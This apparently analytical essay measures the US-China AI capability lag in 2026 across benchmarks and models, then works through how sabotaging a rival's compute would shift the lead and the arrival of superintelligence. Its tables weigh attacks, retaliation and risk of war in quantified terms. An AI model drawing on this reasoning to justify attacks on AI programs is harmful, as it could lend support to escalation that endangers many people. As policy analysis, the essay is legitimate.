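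CAISI is part of the leading country's government, so its choice of tests deserves scrutiny too. It committed to the full set before seeing results, which partly addresses this concern, but outsiders can't rerun the non-public tests. An earlier report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, shows the same pattern. Moonshot's 2025 model nearly matched GPT-5 on a broad knowledge test (89.3% against 89.8%) but scored far lower on a cybersecurity test (40% against 73.5%).

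Analysts also disagree about when a follower has caught up. Epoch AI gets its four-month figure by counting an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months.

Percentages cause a different problem, because most capability scales have no natural zero. CAISI scores DeepSeek V4 at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so DeepSeek V4 is 37% lower. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every score, its predictions about which tasks each model would solve would stay the same, but the gap would be 20%. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 12 times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task.

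The same caution applies to reports of a rapidly closing gap. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article. By October the figure was around 3%, according to the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A falling percentage on one leaderboard is evidence that the gap there is narrowing, but converting the gap to months requires knowing how fast the leader's score is rising.

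A gap in ECI scores can be converted into months. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. Open models were 8 points behind in early 2026, or about seven months of progress at that rate. This is closer to the strict estimate of six months than to the headline figure of four.

### The gap after Kimi K3

America's AI lead seemed to have disappeared when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Until then, American leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

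Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 in that test by 1,679 points to 1,631. If these ratings work like chess ratings, people preferred Kimi K3's work in about 57% of comparisons. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, Kimi K3 solved about 39% while some American models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder. When British and American government testers compared the models' cyberattack abilities, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

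The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated that Kimi K3 lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on ECI, using a preliminary score. Kimi K3 was strong at agent tasks and short coding problems, which together make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, pointed out that the preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so the model may only have continued progress at the usual pace.

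The newest measurements are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 3, 2026). Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and counted back from the day each model's weights became public to the first closed model with an equal or higher score.

| Model and date | Scale | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July | Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 |
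| Kimi K3, July | Progress Index | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3, July | ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 4 | Progress Index | 2.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 3 | Progress Index | 3.1 |

The last two rows describe the same model. A follower's lag grows by a day every day between its releases, then drops when its next model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index at its October launch, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). An average over many days, like Epoch AI's, is therefore more reliable than a launch-day measurement.

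All these figures compare released models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and gave it to selected partners. Chinese labs also have unreleased models, so the part of the lead that these figures miss could be longer or shorter than six weeks.

Four months is a reasonable working figure for the American lead at the end of 2026. The lead is probably longer on private tests and in hard mathematics and cybersecurity.

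### Looking back and looking ahead

The lags so far are backward-looking, measuring how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. scaling01 also estimates a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two would be equal if both sides progressed at the same steady pace. For Kimi K3, the backward gap was about five months, but extending the Chinese trend gave 11 months from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April to an equally good Chinese model. Extending Moonshot's own, steeper trend gave 8.6 months, or December 23, 2026.

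Moonshot may have matched Mythos Preview sooner than forecast. By scaling01's estimate, Fable 5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks above Fable 5 in Raschka's figures. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, six and a half months after Mythos Preview. But Kimi K3 fared better on Artificial Analysis's scales than on ECI, so this doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

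A forecast like this is a better guide to the effect of damage than the backward gap, which shows no effect until the damaged side's next models are late.

### When absolute delay counts

People who think advanced AI will be dangerous whoever builds it want time for researchers to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, while companies fix vulnerable software and governments negotiate. Delaney values each option by multiplying the chance of solving alignment by the value of the future that would follow. If the United States and China slow down together, there is extra time to solve alignment and both countries share the future. If America races to superintelligence, there is no extra time and America dominates the future. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone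 who thinks more time would barely help would not.

For this purpose, the relevant delay is in when any program first reaches the milestone. Damaging the second-place program causes no such delay, and damaging the leader delays the milestone only until the runner-up reaches it. If the leader is two months ahead of a program in another country and loses five months, the other program reaches the milestone first, two months later than the leader would have.

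Delaney suggests that an attack could end up delaying both sides. A state frightened enough of superintelligence to attack a rival's program would probably also accept limits on its own program in return for the rival slowing down. The attacker would then be offering to give up any lead it had gained from the attack. If it kept racing instead, Delaney expects the damaged side would probably escalate.

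### When the lead counts

Anthropic wants policies that secure a lead of 12 to 24 months for the United States and its allies. It describes the competition as an indefinite contest rather than a race with a finish line, and says the side with the better models keeps an advantage at each stage. Its example is Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks by itself. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before American defenders had anything similar.

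The company also argues that a long lead makes AI safer, because in a close race labs feel more pressure to release models without careful testing and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It expects safety talks with China to go best while the United States has a large advantage.

This works only if the leader uses part of the lead for caution. A lab that is 12 months ahead can take three extra months to test a model and still be nine months ahead, but it can also use all 12 to get further ahead. A long lead also gives the follower a stronger reason to attack. According to Delaney, China would see less need for sabotage if it expected to follow closely, since the United States would then never be far enough ahead to dominate it.

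Delaney points out that superintelligence has no sharp threshold that would make a country supreme if it got there a week before its rivals. If Chinese AI always stays nearly as good as American AI, China is unlikely to lose its power even if it reaches every milestone second. On this view, a lead in months matters because of the capability gap it produces.

### What a month is worth

In November 2026, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, about twice as fast as the seven-month trend in its 2025 data. A lead of a given length now corresponds to a larger difference in ability:

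ratio of time horizons = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Lead | If time horizons double every 7 months | If they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | about 100 times |

A four-month lead today represents as much progress as an eight-month lead did at the old pace. If China's lag really has halved since 2025, the ratio between the two sides' time horizons may hardly have changed. At the current pace, the lead Anthropic wants would mean that American models could handle tasks ten to a hundred times as long as Chinese models could.

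Time horizons mostly measure software work, but ECI scores show a similar pattern. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. Fable 5 scored about 160 in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That 14-point gain took five months, compared with a year on the earlier trend. At the faster pace, an 8-point gap represents about three months of progress instead of seven.

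Whether an absolute delay is also worth more depends on how people use the time. Diplomats who need a year to negotiate a treaty need that year however fast AI improves. For people fixing vulnerable software before AI systems can exploit it, each month of delay holds back a larger jump in attackers' ability than it used to.

### One loss counted both ways

Suppose a rival loses half its research compute for six months, then returns to the level it would have had without the damage. With the illustrative parameters from the section on growth models, the slowdown factor is about 1.68, so the rival makes 6 ÷ 1.68, or 3.6, months of progress in those six months. It ends up 2.4 months behind its baseline and stays there, because its pace returns to normal but it never makes up the lost work. A milestone that was two months away arrives 1.4 months late, and any milestone that was more than 3.6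 months away arrives 2.4 months late.

The change in the lead depends on the other side. In the table, the two sides start four months apart and all numbers are in months. The last column shows how much later anyone in the world first reaches the milestone.

| Situation | Rival's delay | Attacker's delay | Attacker's position | Delay to the first arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival was behind | 2.4 | 0 | 4 ahead → 6.4 ahead | 0 |
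| Rival was ahead | 2.4 | 0 | 4 behind → 1.6 behind | 2.4 |
| Rival was behind and copies the attacker | 1.2 | 0 | 4 ahead → 5.2 ahead | 0 |
| Rival was ahead and the attacker copies it | 2.4 | 1.2 | 4 behind → 2.8 behind | 2.4 |
| Rival was behind and retaliates equally | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4 ahead → 4 ahead | 2.4 |
| Rival was behind and the attacker loses chip supply | 2.4 | 2.3 | 4 ahead → 4.1 ahead | 2.3 |

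In the copying rows, the follower gets half its progress from the leader's methods and models. Damage to the follower doesn't slow that half, so the follower loses only 1.2 months. When the leader is damaged instead, the follower also loses 1.2 months because it has less to copy. A damaged follower could still erase the lead by stealing the leader's newest weights.

In the last row, fighting disrupts deliveries, and the attacker has on average a quarter less research compute than planned for a year. This slows its research by a factor of 1.24 and sets it back 2.3 months. Losing about 70% of a year's new chips would cause this shortage if the attacker's stock of chips would otherwise have doubled in nine months. Retaliation can also do more damage than the original attack. If the attacker loses half its research compute for a year instead of six months, it is set back 4.9 months and its lead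 falls from 4 months to 1.6.

Absolute months and the change in the lead give opposite results for the same attack. If the rival was already behind and nothing else happens, the attacker's lead grows by more than half. At the current doubling time, its models go from handling tasks 2.2 times as long as the rival's to 3.4 times as long. But nobody gains time to prepare, because the attacker's own program still reaches the milestone on schedule. If the rival retaliates equally, the world gains 2.4 months to prepare and the lead is unchanged.

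A change of 2.4 months would also be hard to detect. The estimates of DeepSeek V4's lag differ by six months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew by a month in four weeks without any damage. An observer would probably need several releases from both sides to distinguish the effect of an attack from ordinary changes in the lag.

### What the example leaves out

The factor of 1.7 applies once a lab has partly adapted. Progress slows more just after the loss. If the rival ran at half speed for all six months, the delay would be three months instead of 2.4. The rival could avoid most of the delay by taking the compute from customers instead of research. If replacements took two years, as a very large data center can take to build, and the rival had half its planned research compute until then, the delay would be almost ten months.

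The example treats each country as a single lab, but a country's lead depends on its best lab at the time. If one American lab loses half its compute while another, a month behind it, loses nothing, the American frontier is set back one month instead of 2.4.

The table also compares only the best models, not how many copies each side can run. A rival that loses half its chips can run half as many AI agents to do research, defend networks or help its armed forces, even if its best model is as good as before. In scaling01's view, this would matter in an all-out war, and measures like ECI don't capture it.

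The calculation leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. If progress depends mainly on how good a lab's current models are, the rival is still 2.4 months late, but the gap in ability grows as both sides speed up. The example also leaves out the costs of the war itself and the rival's reaction, which could be a government takeover of its remaining chips or a much larger effort, like Iraq's after the strike on Osirak.

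The result also depends on the starting lead, which analysts can't measure well. An attacker that started two months behind would end up 12 days ahead, and the milestone would arrive two months late. An attacker that started eight months behind would still be more than five months behind. In the same month, analysts variously estimated that DeepSeek V4 was two months and eight months behind the American frontier.
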